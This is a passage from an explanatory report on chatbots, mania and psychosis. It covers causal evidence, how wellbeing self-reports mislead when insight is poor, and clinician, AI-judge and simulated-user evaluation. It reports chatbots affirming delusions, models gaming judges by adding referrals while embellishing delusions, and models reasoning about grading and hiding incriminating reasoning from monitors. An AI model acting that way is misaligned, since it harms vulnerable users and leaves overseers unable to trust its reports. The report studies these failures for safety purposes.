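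The host also showed Turley a chart of "smiling" retention curves, in which the share of people still using ChatGPT falls at first and later rises as some return. Turley attributed this to people needing months to discover what they can use it for, and to search and personalisation making it more useful. People with bipolar disorder who lose interest when well and return in their next episode would produce the same curve, although they are too few to explain the overall pattern.

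In June 2026, a group of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on user retention and sycophancy, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). OpenAI said it took their concerns seriously and would engage constructively. The records could show how heavily OpenAI weighed return rates in other launch decisions.

### Does illness drive use, or does use drive illness?

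A company's response to heavy use should depend on whether long sessions make mania worse or result from it. In the first case, a limit on messages could protect people. In the second, a limit would remove a symptom, but the person would still be awake at night, doing something else.

Heavy chatbot use is associated with poor mental health more generally. In a month-long study, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. But lonely or unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more, and the study looked at general emotional wellbeing rather than psychosis.

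*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a case in which heavy use seems to have preceded the mania. A man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis. He gradually turned to deeply personal matters, at first asking for advice on self-development. Over eight weeks of intense use, he developed a severe manic episode with delusions of grandeur and delusions of reference (the belief that unrelated events have special personal meaning).

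His delusions concerned the US tariffs of April 2025. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market, which would protect Europe. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. As his behaviour became more erratic, he agreed to enter a psychiatric ward, where staff gave him benzodiazepine sedatives against his will. The mania and delusions faded gradually after he left. Seven months later, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

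Østergaard and his co-author, Klaus Munkholm, conclude that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The man had an ordinary reason to start using ChatGPT, and doctors found no physical illness or drug use that would explain the episode. But first episodes of mania often begin in early adulthood, and early mania can look like enthusiasm about a thesis. Some of his increasing use may therefore have been the first sign of the illness. His recovery doesn't show whether the chatbot caused the episode, because it followed medication and a hospital stay as well as any break from the chatbot.

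Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the order of messages to test whether chatbots influence users' delusions or only echo them. They took chat logs from 19 people who had had delusions while using chatbots, and used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion. They then compared two statistical models. In the first, chatbots could echo users' delusions but had no effect on what users wrote next. The second allowed influence in both directions and fitted the logs much better. Using the second model, the researchers estimated that a chatbot's earlier delusional messages raised the odds of a delusional next message from the user by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and the odds of another from the chatbot by a factor of about three.

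The chatbots' messages therefore helped to predict the users' messages, but this does not show that the chatbots caused what users wrote. If a user's mania worsens during the night, both sides of the conversation may become more delusional. Labelling errors could also make the chatbots appear to influence users. The language model missed about a fifth of the user messages that human raters considered delusional. When it missed one, the chatbot's agreeing reply could still indicate that the user was delusional, and so help to predict the user's next message without influencing it. The study also measured what people wrote, not how much they used the chatbot.

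Following people with bipolar disorder through several episodes, and recording their sleep separately, would give better evidence on timing. If the illness increases chatbot use, sleep should usually shorten before use rises, and phone calls, spending and other activities should increase along with use. If chatbot use brings on episodes, it should rise first, while the rest of the person's life still looks normal. Some cases would be hard to classify, because people lose sleep when they stay up late with a chatbot, and sleep loss can itself set off mania.

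Researchers can also study what happens when a company changes a chatbot for everyone at once. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, or perhaps 100,000 people, were still using it every day. The company chose that date without regard to any one person's illness, so a change in those users' symptoms soon afterwards would be evidence of the chatbot's effect on them. But some users could move to another agreeable chatbot, and others might become distressed at losing one they loved.

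A randomised experiment would give the clearest answer. Mehta and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to provoke delusions on purpose, but a company could test changes it expects to help. It could give a random half of a large group firmer reminders to take a break, or a nightly limit on messages, and compare how many people in each half showed signs of psychosis or mania. Randomly assigning people to a more or less agreeable version would test the effect of the chatbot's answers instead of the amount of use.

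Such a test would have to be large, but ChatGPT has enough users for it. If 0.07% of people in one group showed signs in a given week, the company would need about 34,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, and about 600,000 in each to detect a 20% increase. False alarms in detection would raise these numbers. The company would also have to examine the same number of messages from each person, since people who write more have more chances to show a sign even if they are no more ill.

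## Self-reported wellbeing when insight is poor

A developer could also ask users about their mental health. Their answers seem closer to what the developer wants to know than approval or return visits, since someone may enjoy a reply that does them no good, or come back every night because they can't sleep. Doctors and drug companies have long relied on such questions in clinical trials, including trials where doctors separately rated patients with schizophrenia. Comparing the patients' ratings with the doctors' gives some idea of how far self-report can be trusted when insight is poor.

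### Patients' ratings and physicians' ratings

At the start of CATIE, the US trial of antipsychotic drugs, participants rated their current mental or emotional health from 1 (the worst possible state) to 100 (the best). They and their physicians also rated the severity of the illness, with higher numbers meaning more severe. Lysaker and colleagues compared these ratings in 1,431 participants, grouped by their scores on Item G12:

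| Impairment of insight | Self-rated mental health | Self-rated severity | Physician-rated severity | Depression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Minimal | 58.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Mild | 59.1 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Moderate | 59.0 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Moderate-severe | 72.7 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Severe or extreme | 74.1 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 2.1 |

The patients whom physicians considered most ill, on average, described themselves as the least ill. They were also the least depressed.

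A developer who used the 1–100 rating as a reward signal would often reward the wrong conversations. Ratings varied widely within each group. If they were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen patient with severe or extreme impairment would give himself a higher rating than one with no impairment about two times in three. A chatbot that had agreed with the impaired patient's delusions would be rewarded for his high rating, whether or not its answers had affected how he felt.

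These figures compare different people at one point in time, so they do not show that losing insight raises a person's score. A grandiose belief could both raise someone's self-rating and reduce his insight, or low mood could make it easier to accept that one is ill. The way clinicians assess insight also contributes to the pattern, because a patient who says he is perfectly well gives the interviewer a reason to score his insight as poor and will also rate his health highly. But the developer would receive the same misleading rating whatever the cause.

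Rewarding improvement in each person's score, instead of the score itself, would remove stable differences between people but not the effect of a change in insight. Lysaker and colleagues also analysed a standard mental health questionnaire that participants filled in again after six and twelve months. The questionnaire score was 2.2 points better for every 10-point fall in a patient's total PANSS symptom score. Patients with poor insight at follow-up scored about 4.5 points better than others with similar symptoms.

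By these estimates, a man whose symptoms improved by 20 points and who also regained insight would gain 4.4 points from the first change and lose 4.5 from the second, so his self-reported score would barely change despite the improvement. But the estimates come from differences between patients, so they cannot confirm that regaining insight would lower any one person's score by 4.5 points.

### The 90% whose ratings held up

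Lysaker and colleagues conclude that poor insight is an uncommon threat to the validity of self-report. Patients' and physicians' severity ratings clearly diverged only at Item G12 scores of 5 or more, which about 10% of participants had. In the other 90%, the two ratings differed by about half a point or less on average, and patients reported a worse quality of life when their symptoms were worse. Most people with schizophrenia in the trial described their health in a way that broadly matched their physicians' view, which is a good reason to keep asking them. The studies of thumbs ratings and return visits did not check those measures against a doctor's assessment.

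Self-report was less informative for the most severely ill. Among people with a total PANSS score below 90, self-reported mental health scores were 2.6 points worse for each additional 10 PANSS points. At 90 and above, the two scores were not significantly related. In the same analysis, poor insight was associated with a self-reported score 8.6 points better, about the same difference as 33 fewer PANSS points among people below 90.

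The 10% also depends on who joined the trial. Someone who is certain that he isn't ill has little reason to volunteer for a study of schizophrenia drugs, and someone in a severe episode may be unable to give consent or complete the questionnaires. People without a diagnosis could not have entered CATIE. Lysaker and colleagues acknowledge that people unwilling to enrol may have different levels of insight. In the Athens study, the median Item G12 score on arrival was 5, so at least half of the patients were in the range where the CATIE patients' ratings diverged from their physicians'.

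Even if 10% were the right figure for chatbot users with schizophrenia, it would matter more in training than in a drug trial. Random assignment puts similar numbers of people with poor insight in each group of a trial, so their inflated ratings largely cancel out when the groups are compared, unless the drug changes insight. But training on their ratings can teach a chatbot to answer them differently from everyone else.

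### The insight paradox

People with better insight into their serious mental illness tend to accept treatment and function better, but they also tend to be more depressed and rate their quality of life lower. Researchers call this the insight paradox. *The association between insight and depressive symptoms in schizophrenia* suggests that the link between insight and depression may come from realising what it means to have a chronic, stigmatised illness, though the strength of the link varies greatly between studies. According to *Clinical and cognitive insight in schizophrenia* (Chen and Gao, 2026), the link is strongest in people who have internalised the stigma, applying society's prejudices about mental illness to themselves.

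A chatbot could therefore help someone and lower their wellbeing score. For example, it might persuade a man who believes he has discovered a new law of physics to show the work to a friend and then see a doctor. He may then stop believing in the discovery and lose confidence in his own mind. In a survey the following week, he could report feeling ashamed and worried about his job. He would have been elated if the chatbot had praised his theory, so a reward based on the survey would favour praise.

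The trial of amisulpride in first-episode psychosis gives some evidence on whether gaining insight lowers wellbeing. Patients rated their wellbeing by how much they agreed with 20 statements, such as "I find it easy to think" and "I have no hope for the future". Lopez-Morinigo and colleagues found that, at the start of the trial, better insight was associated with slightly lower wellbeing (a correlation of −0.11) and slightly more depression (0.16). Four weeks later, neither link was significant. Patients whose insight had improved reported neither worse wellbeing nor more depression than would otherwise have been expected. Average wellbeing rose from 81.5 to 89.5 out of 120.

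This is reassuring about helping patients gain insight, but these patients were taking an antipsychotic that was also reducing their symptoms. A chatbot user who begins to suspect that he is ill might wait weeks for treatment, afraid and without any relief from his symptoms. These results also cover only four weeks. *Modeling the Longitudinal Effects of Insight on Depression, Quality of Life* followed French patients for a year and, according to Lopez-Morinigo and colleagues, found that insight directly worsened mood, quality of life and suicidality.

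Depression may also improve insight, or appear to. Lopez-Morinigo and colleagues point out that depressed people may more readily recall bad experiences, including their illness, and so score higher on insight. In that case, helping someone recognise an illness would not necessarily make them sadder. The effect on a training signal is therefore uncertain and may be small on average. Developers should still take it seriously when a user's wellbeing falls after an honest answer, because someone who has just understood that they are ill may need support.

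### Feeling well as a symptom of mania

In mania, feeling unusually well can be part of the illness. The Internal State Scale, a questionnaire for people with bipolar disorder, takes this into account. It has separate subscales for wellbeing and for activation, which covers experiences such as racing thoughts. *Feasibility randomised controlled trial of Recovery-focused Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Older Adults* gives the cut-off for mania or its milder form, hypomania, as an activation score above 200 together with a wellbeing score above 125. The two subscales distinguish four states:

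| | Lower wellbeing | Higher wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower activation** | Depression | Normal mood |
| **Higher activation** | Mixed state | Mania or hypomania |

A survey that measured only wellbeing would not distinguish people who had recovered from people who were manic. If a chatbot's answers kept a manic user awake and excited, his score could stay as high as that of someone who was well.

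The Altman Self-Rating Mania Scale also counts some good feelings as symptoms. *Sleep disturbance as a marker of postpartum psychosis risk* lists its five items as elevated mood, increased self-confidence, less need for sleep, more talkativeness and more activity. Each item is scored from 0 to 4, and a total of 6 or more suggests a high probability of mania or hypomania and a need for further assessment. One of its statements, quoted in *Transdiagnostic group cognitive behaviour therapy for anxiety in bipolar disorder*, is "I feel happier or more cheerful than usual all of the time". Agreeing with it raises the mania score, but a developer measuring wellbeing would count that answer as a success.

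People can give useful answers to such questions without knowing that they are ill. A man can accurately report that he sleeps three hours and has never felt more confident, yet see nothing wrong with either. This may be why the scales work at all in mania. According to *Pilot Testing in the Wild*, Altman scores are stable when people repeat the test (0.86 to 0.89) and correlate with interviewers' ratings. *Adaptive Associations between Social Cognition and Emotion Regulation are Absent in Schizophrenia* reports that the activation items of the Internal State Scale correlate highly with clinicians' ratings of mania. *Does perfectionism in bipolar disorder pedigrees mediate associations between anxiety/stress and mood* reports moderate agreement between that scale's classifications and clinicians'.

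Mood reports made on phones and computers give less consistent results. *Electronic self-monitoring of mood using IT platforms in adult patients* reviews seven articles that compared bipolar patients' electronic mood reports with clinicians' mania ratings. Two articles, with 64 patients in total, found a significant correlation. Another, with 18 patients, found one after six weeks of self-monitoring but not at the start, perhaps because patients had learned to notice their symptoms.

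Da Silva and colleagues found that many manic people do not report elevated mood. A wellbeing survey would miss their illness too, because a normal score looks like a good result. Others are irritable or in a mixed state and may report feeling terrible, so a wellbeing reward would not always favour keeping someone manic.

Symptoms can also affect whether people think they need help. Among the Taiwanese inpatients studied by Chang and Huang, those whose need for sleep had fallen more reported less need for treatment on a questionnaire (a correlation of −0.45). A user like this would have little reason to mention his sleeplessness in a general survey, because it would feel like extra energy to him.

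### Wellbeing in chatbot trials

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial of chatbots and wellbeing, a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires covered loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, but the trial did not measure psychosis or mania.

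A manic user who phones everyone he knows could score well on the first two measures, and he might deny that his chatbot use was a problem. Fang and colleagues caution that self-report assumes accurate and truthful answers, but a user without insight can answer truthfully and still be inaccurate. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one improved or worsened wellbeing overall. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, far less than someone who talks to it through the night.

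Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) also surveyed ordinary ChatGPT users through a pop-up for a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, and received 4,076 responses. They warn that people who chose to respond may differ from those who didn't, and that answers may reflect how users see themselves more than what they do. To check, they ran automated classifiers on the users' conversations. They linked survey answers to accounts for research, and a developer would need the same link to train on such answers.

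Later trials used broader measures. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after a month of chatbot use. Relationship-seeking chatbots improved mood temporarily but had no lasting benefit for wellbeing. A rating taken right after a conversation can therefore mislead a developer even when the user's insight is intact.

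The researchers measured general wellbeing with the WHO-5, a five-item questionnaire on how often people have recently felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life. Someone with elated mania could score highly on most of these items. The cheerfulness and activity items also overlap with items on the Altman scale, where high scores indicate illness.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) compared users of Flourish, a wellbeing app, with a control group after two, four and six weeks. Participants who received the app reported a greater sense of belonging, while the control group stayed about the same. The comparison makes it easier to attribute the average improvement to the app.

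One study did measure a possible sign of psychosis or mania. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 users of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Users answered questions about life satisfaction, relationships and sleep, and rated the statement "I have special abilities that others do not" from 1 (not at all) to 4 (completely). A person with a grandiose delusion can sincerely agree with this statement, so the question does not rely on users recognizing that they are ill. After four weeks, life satisfaction had risen from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10 and sleep quality from 4.38 to 5.02, while average grandiosity barely changed, from 2.19 to 2.18.

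Rare harm could occur without noticeably changing the average. Among ChatGPT's weekly users, 0.07% show possible signs of mania or psychosis. If the same share of users in this study had developed either condition, that would be about one person. Even if that person went from the lowest grandiosity score to the highest, the average would rise by only about 0.002. Counting the people whose grandiosity rose sharply would be more informative than comparing averages, although a study of this size would still find very few.

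The Ash study also included only people who completed the questionnaire at both times, and they used the app more than a random sample of its users. It probably missed people who had stopped using the app or gone into hospital. There was no control group, and two of the researchers worked for Slingshot. The improvements in sleep and life satisfaction may be real, but the study cannot show that the chatbot caused them or that nobody became manic.

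### Whether developers train on such reports

No chatbot developer is publicly known to train on users' reports of their wellbeing, although the title *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) calls for making wellbeing a goal. OpenAI's promise to give weight to long-term satisfaction did not specify a wellbeing questionnaire.

Slingshot is an especially useful example because it collects such reports and has described its training in detail. Van Swearingen and colleagues write that the rewards for purpose-built mental health chatbots focus on "health improvement and clinical appropriateness", in addition to or instead of use and satisfaction. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained a version of Ash. The company built a model to predict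 39 aspects of users' behaviour after each answer, including whether users would agree, complain, show appreciation, report having acted or return on later days. The reward was a weighted combination of these predictions.

Zhu and colleagues did not use changes in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, because these were "not measurable at this scale". Many users never complete surveys, and those who do may be unrepresentative. An app, however, records return visits automatically. They also argue that people must return to benefit, and cite earlier research that associated heavier use of Ash with greater improvement on the PHQ-9. In a live A/B test, the trained version increased both retention and behaviours that the team considered therapeutic.

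Their simulations also illustrate how a chatbot can appear to improve wellbeing without doing so. When the team rewarded only signs of a good relationship with the chatbot, such as agreement, simulated users became more likely to return and expressed less distress. But they wrote shorter messages, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that the users were disclosing less rather than feeling better. The team therefore based the reward on several kinds of behaviour to limit such effects.

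The combination was not designed to deal with delusions. Zhu and colleagues class "gaining an insight", in the everyday sense of understanding something new, as constructive user behaviour. Some Claude users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs wrote "you've opened my eyes", and a classifier could easily mislabel that as progress.

An earlier mental health app, MoodBuster, took a similar approach. The algorithm described in *pH-RL* (2021) used the mood ratings that users entered as information about each person's state, but its reward measured adherence, meaning how much people used the app.

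## Replacing user approval with clinicians, written principles and AI judges

Ratings, return visits and wellbeing surveys all depend on how the user reacts. A developer can avoid relying on the user's reaction by having someone else judge the chatbot's answers. The woman who believes her neighbours and employer are watching her might still press thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees. But if the reward came from a psychiatrist's judgement of the answer, her click would not affect training.

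### From a clinician's opinion to a reward

Clinicians can write ideal answers for a model to imitate, or rate answers that models have written. Both are slow. If reading a conversation and rating the answer takes three minutes, a million ratings take 50,000 hours. To assess more answers, developers can turn the clinicians' views into a written guide and give it to an AI judge, a language model instructed to assess another model's answers. The judge scores each answer against the guide, and the developer can use the score as a reward signal or a test result.

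OpenAI worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors on the version of GPT-5 that it released in October 2025. Some wrote ideal answers to mental health prompts, and others rated or analysed models' answers. OpenAI's guides, which it calls taxonomies, describe the features of sensitive conversations and good and bad ways to respond. The company uses them to teach its models and track their performance, but did not say whether AI judges' scores served as the reward.

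Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers. On difficult mental health conversations, they found 39% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, in a sample of 677. OpenAI also estimated the change in real use. AI judges scored its automated test, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The share of desired answers on that test rose from 27% to 92%, so undesired answers fell by about 90%.

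| Measure | Compared with | Fall in undesired answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' ratings | GPT-4o | 39% |
| OpenAI's estimate for difficult conversations in real use | GPT-5, August 2025 | 65% |
| AI judges' scores on a difficult test set | GPT-5, August 2025 | 90% |

The AI judges recorded the largest improvement and the clinicians the smallest. The different comparison models and the choice of test cases may each explain part of the gap. OpenAI built the test set around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Models answer the same message differently each time, so some of those failures would have disappeared on a second try without new training. Training may also have improved the features described in the guide more than the other things clinicians look for. OpenAI gave only the relative change in the clinicians' ratings, so undesired answers could have fallen from 50%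 to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%.

### How far clinicians agree

OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable only 71–77% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance. Two clinicians who each rejected half of the answers at random would agree on 50% of them, and two who each rejected a fifth at random would agree on 68%. A statistic called kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement of 74%, the midpoint of OpenAI's range, gives a kappa of 0.48 if each clinician rejects half of the answers, but 0.19 if each rejects a fifth. OpenAI calls the clinicians' reliability "fair".

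How disagreement among clinicians affects a reward depends on why they disagree. Two clinicians would agree about 74% of the time if each independently made mistakes on 15% of answers. A majority vote of three would then be right about 94% of the time, so a developer could fix the problem by paying for more ratings. But two clinicians would also agree about 74% of the time if 15% of clinicians consistently held the opposite view to the rest. In that case, more ratings would only establish more precisely what most clinicians think.

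Evidence suggests that psychiatrists differ consistently in how they rate chatbot answers. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers from four language models to invented mental health messages. After a 90-minute training session, the psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and potential for harm. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the answers. Of the conditions covered, they disagreed most about psychosis.

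The psychiatrists differed most on whether a chatbot had made its limits clear. One gave 92% of answers a 2 for lacking an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help without claiming to provide therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that the second gave a 4. An average of 3 would represent neither view, and training a model to raise that average would apply a standard that no psychiatrist in the study held.

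They also had different priorities. One looked first for anything that could hurt someone, while another worried about safe answers "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". An answer could harm someone in psychosis by confirming a delusion or by driving them away from help.

The study probably understates how much psychiatrists agree about very bad answers. Most of the answers came from capable models and scored fairly high, and when answers are similar in quality, small differences between raters account for more of the variation. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how common each view is. Still, OpenAI's 92% on its automated test measures how often answers followed OpenAI's guide, and a randomly chosen clinician might approve of considerably fewer.

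### How well AI judges apply a guide

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges could replace human raters. They took descriptions of patients with psychosis from the clinical literature and had Claude rewrite them as messages from the patient. Four language models each answered 16 of these messages. Two people then scored the 64 answers on seven yes-or-no criteria developed with psychologists and psychiatrists, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

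Three AI judges scored the same answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most closely with the human scores, with a kappa of 0.75, close to the 0.80 between the two people. The weakest judge had a kappa of 0.56, and a majority vote of all three had 0.74.

The judges were much better at some criteria than others. Gemini matched the human scores perfectly on whether an answer suggested professional help. On whether an answer embellished the delusion, the majority vote's agreement with the human scores was only 0.34. In one answer that the researchers considered clearly inappropriate, Llama told a user who claimed to have magical powers that they should create a "protective barrier" against the forces supposedly attacking them. If the judges' scores served as a reward, training would reliably favour suggesting professional help but would be less reliable at discouraging advice like this.

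The human raters had no clinical training, so the study shows how well AI judges match briefed non-specialists. Because every message described psychosis, the results cannot be used to estimate how often the judges would wrongly penalise an answer to a novelist inventing a conspiracy, or to someone whose employer really was watching him.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, describes a broader test that did not focus on psychosis. In it, an AI judge matched the majority view of human experts in 83.3% of the cases reviewed (kappa = 0.67).

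An AI judge that applies a guide perfectly will still reproduce any mistakes in it, and guides written with clinicians' help can conflict. OpenAI published a sample answer to a terrified user who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The answer denies outright that any aircraft can do this, offers grounding exercises, suggests talking to a professional, and asks what feels most frightening. Under Reese and colleagues' criteria, a response is at fault if it challenges a delusion, gives advice other than a referral, or encourages the user to continue the conversation. OpenAI's sample answer would therefore fail at least three of the seven criteria.

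Reese and colleagues discourage challenging a user's beliefs because the user may respond by looking for more evidence. Yet they also cite guidelines that recommend helping patients to re-evaluate their beliefs and consider other explanations. These recommendations may both be right, since a therapist can do this gently over months with a patient who trusts them, while a chatbot may have only one message. But a developer has to choose whether to reward a chatbot in training for saying that the aircraft can't steal thoughts or for leaving the subject alone.

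A developer can make a reward more consistent by dropping the qualities on which raters disagree. *TherapyGym* (2026), which trains therapy chatbots using a standard rating scale for cognitive therapy, excluded two qualities because human raters agreed too little about them. One was guided discovery, in which a therapist asks questions that help patients examine their own beliefs. This skill could be especially useful with a delusion, but a reward that omits it gives a chatbot no credit for using it.

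### What the written principles ask for

Developers also write general principles for their models. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced, a language model picks the answers that better follow a list of principles, and its choices replace some human ratings. One principle can cover many situations that no clinician has rated.

In October 2025, OpenAI made several mental health goals more explicit in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Whether or not the user likes the answer, models should avoid affirming "ungrounded beliefs" that may be related to distress, respond safely and with empathy to possible signs of delusion or mania, and support users' relationships with other people.

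A year later, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the new version, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of it. If a manic man asks for help putting his savings into an invention, his instruction is clear but may conflict with what he values when he is well. A model or an AI judge therefore has to decide whether to treat his instruction as the clearest sign of what he values.

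Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, Claude should consider people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, and should avoid flattery and attempts to maximise engagement. The constitution permits reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. This test is sensible for someone who uses a chatbot to write code, but it is harder to apply in psychosis. A woman who believes that only Claude understands the plot against her might reflect for a long time and still endorse relying on it. A judge applying the test would have to estimate what she would think if she were well.

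### Tests with simulated users

Developers have also begun to test models in long conversations, with a language model playing the user. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the simulated user adapts to the chatbot's answers and tries to draw out bad ones. The score is the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with OpenAI's policy. In mental health conversations, six versions released in 2026 scored between 97.7% and 99.6%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

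These scores are high for tests that OpenAI designed to be difficult, but they measure individual messages, and a delusion can grow over a long conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.1%, which means 1.9% of its messages contained violations. If those violations were spread at random, 44% of conversations with 30 chatbot messages would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower, because violations are likely to cluster in a few conversations.

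In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI's mental health tests measure whether an answer broke company policy, when what matters is whether it helped or harmed the user. A bland answer might comply with the policy and still leave a frightened person without help.

In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published an independent evaluation that also found progress. It used more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 model variants and users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but sometimes responded poorly in ambiguous situations, such as role-play about suicide. The early weeks of a psychosis may also be hard to recognise, because the user has not yet said anything impossible.

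OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and used broad criteria. The new test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, also covers everyday conversations. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-written news brief, reports that the test has 1,215 invented conversations and 5,262 weighted criteria, about four per conversation. OpenAI now uses it alongside the simulated conversations, as in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

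Invented conversations protect privacy better than real conversations with someone in psychosis, which may contain a medical history and accusations against named relatives. Jafari and colleagues used no real user data, and Reese and colleagues used published case descriptions partly to avoid handling sensitive clinical records.

Sixteen tidy case descriptions cannot represent the variety of what people in psychosis write, and a language model playing a manic user may be more coherent than a real one. To make its simulations more realistic, Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to their chatbots. Someone still has to analyse real conversations, but far fewer people need to see them than if developers trained on them directly.

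Test results can also differ from what happens in use. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1% on simulated self-harm conversations, down from 96.7% for the previous default model, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers when it tried the new model with real users. The simulation may have exaggerated the problem, or the trial with real users may have missed it. OpenAI said it would investigate the difference.

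### Learning to satisfy the judge

A model trained on a judge's scores can learn to exploit them. In the veto experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to avoid an AI judge's objections by talking users out of booking tickets instead of lying about failed bookings. When a user has delusions about a plot, a chatbot could learn to add a helpline number, a breathing exercise and a suggestion to see a doctor to every answer while still discussing the plot as if it were real. Judges like those that Reese and colleagues tested would reliably detect the referral but often miss that the chatbot had embellished the delusion.

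OpenAI warns that longer answers can score better on its general health tests without being more useful, because they have more chances to meet the criteria. It therefore adjusts scores for length, deducting about three points out of 100 on its HealthBench test for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI looks for what it calls metagaming, where a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which makes the reasoning a less dependable check. These findings are about the model's general behaviour, and OpenAI did not report them as a problem in mental health conversations.

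A developer could look for such problems by regularly asking clinicians to rate a new sample of the AI judge's highest-scoring answers, without showing them the scores. If the judge's scores kept rising while the clinicians' ratings stayed the same, the model would probably be learning to get higher scores without giving better answers.

### Collusion and the reliability of preference data

The psychiatrist Hina Tahseen proposes in *When AI Colludes* (May 2026) that clinicians could also assess whether the preferences themselves are reliable. In psychiatry, collusion means accepting a patient's unreliable account without checking it against observation, other people's accounts or the usual pattern of the illness. Tahseen writes that the clinician's job is "not to disbelieve, but to test the account". Failing to test it is an error even when the patient is sincere.

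Tahseen argues that an AI system can produce something like collusion under three conditions:

- it takes input from a source whose reliability nobody has assessed;
- training rewards agreement with that input;
- nothing in the system corroborates the input.

A preference model trained on thumbs ratings from people with delusions would meet all three. The comparison fits less well for the first phase of training, which comes before any human feedback. The text in that phase may be biased, but it includes textbooks and research papers, and no user is rewarding agreement.

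Tahseen also explains where the analogy fails. A chatbot has no intentions and no relationship with the patient of the kind that can cloud a clinician's judgement. Millions of unidentified users take the patient's place, and the clinician's role is spread among the people who select and label data, none of whom has a professional duty to a particular user. The term therefore describes how a system works, without implying that anyone behaved badly.

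Sycophancy already covers a chatbot's excessive agreement, but collusion draws attention to the person whose approval trained the chatbot. A developer who measures only sycophancy might make the chatbot less agreeable with everyone, whereas one who examined the reliability of the ratings could exclude or correct those from conversations about delusions.

Tahseen goes too far in saying that psychiatric expertise is absent from the design of preference data, since clinicians were already writing and rating answers for OpenAI in 2025. The narrower claim is more convincing, because those clinicians assessed the chatbot's answers, not whether a user's approval of them is meaningful. Filters for high-quality text and principles such as helpfulness and honesty also don't necessarily address the reliability of what users say about themselves.

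Tahseen proposes that developers and clinicians write rules for labelling preference data, specifying when raters should prefer an answer that challenges a distorted account to one that affirms it. They would publish the rules and how well raters agreed when applying them, then compare a model's behaviour before and after training on the new labels. Tahseen also wants international guidelines for trustworthy medical AI to require checks on whether self-reports in training data are reliable.

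Tahseen acknowledges that no one has yet tested whether this would make chatbots safer. Jafari and colleagues' results suggest that agreeing on the labels would be difficult, especially for psychosis. The rules might work best for extreme cases where psychiatrists are less likely to disagree, such as an answer that confirms a user's belief that they are God.

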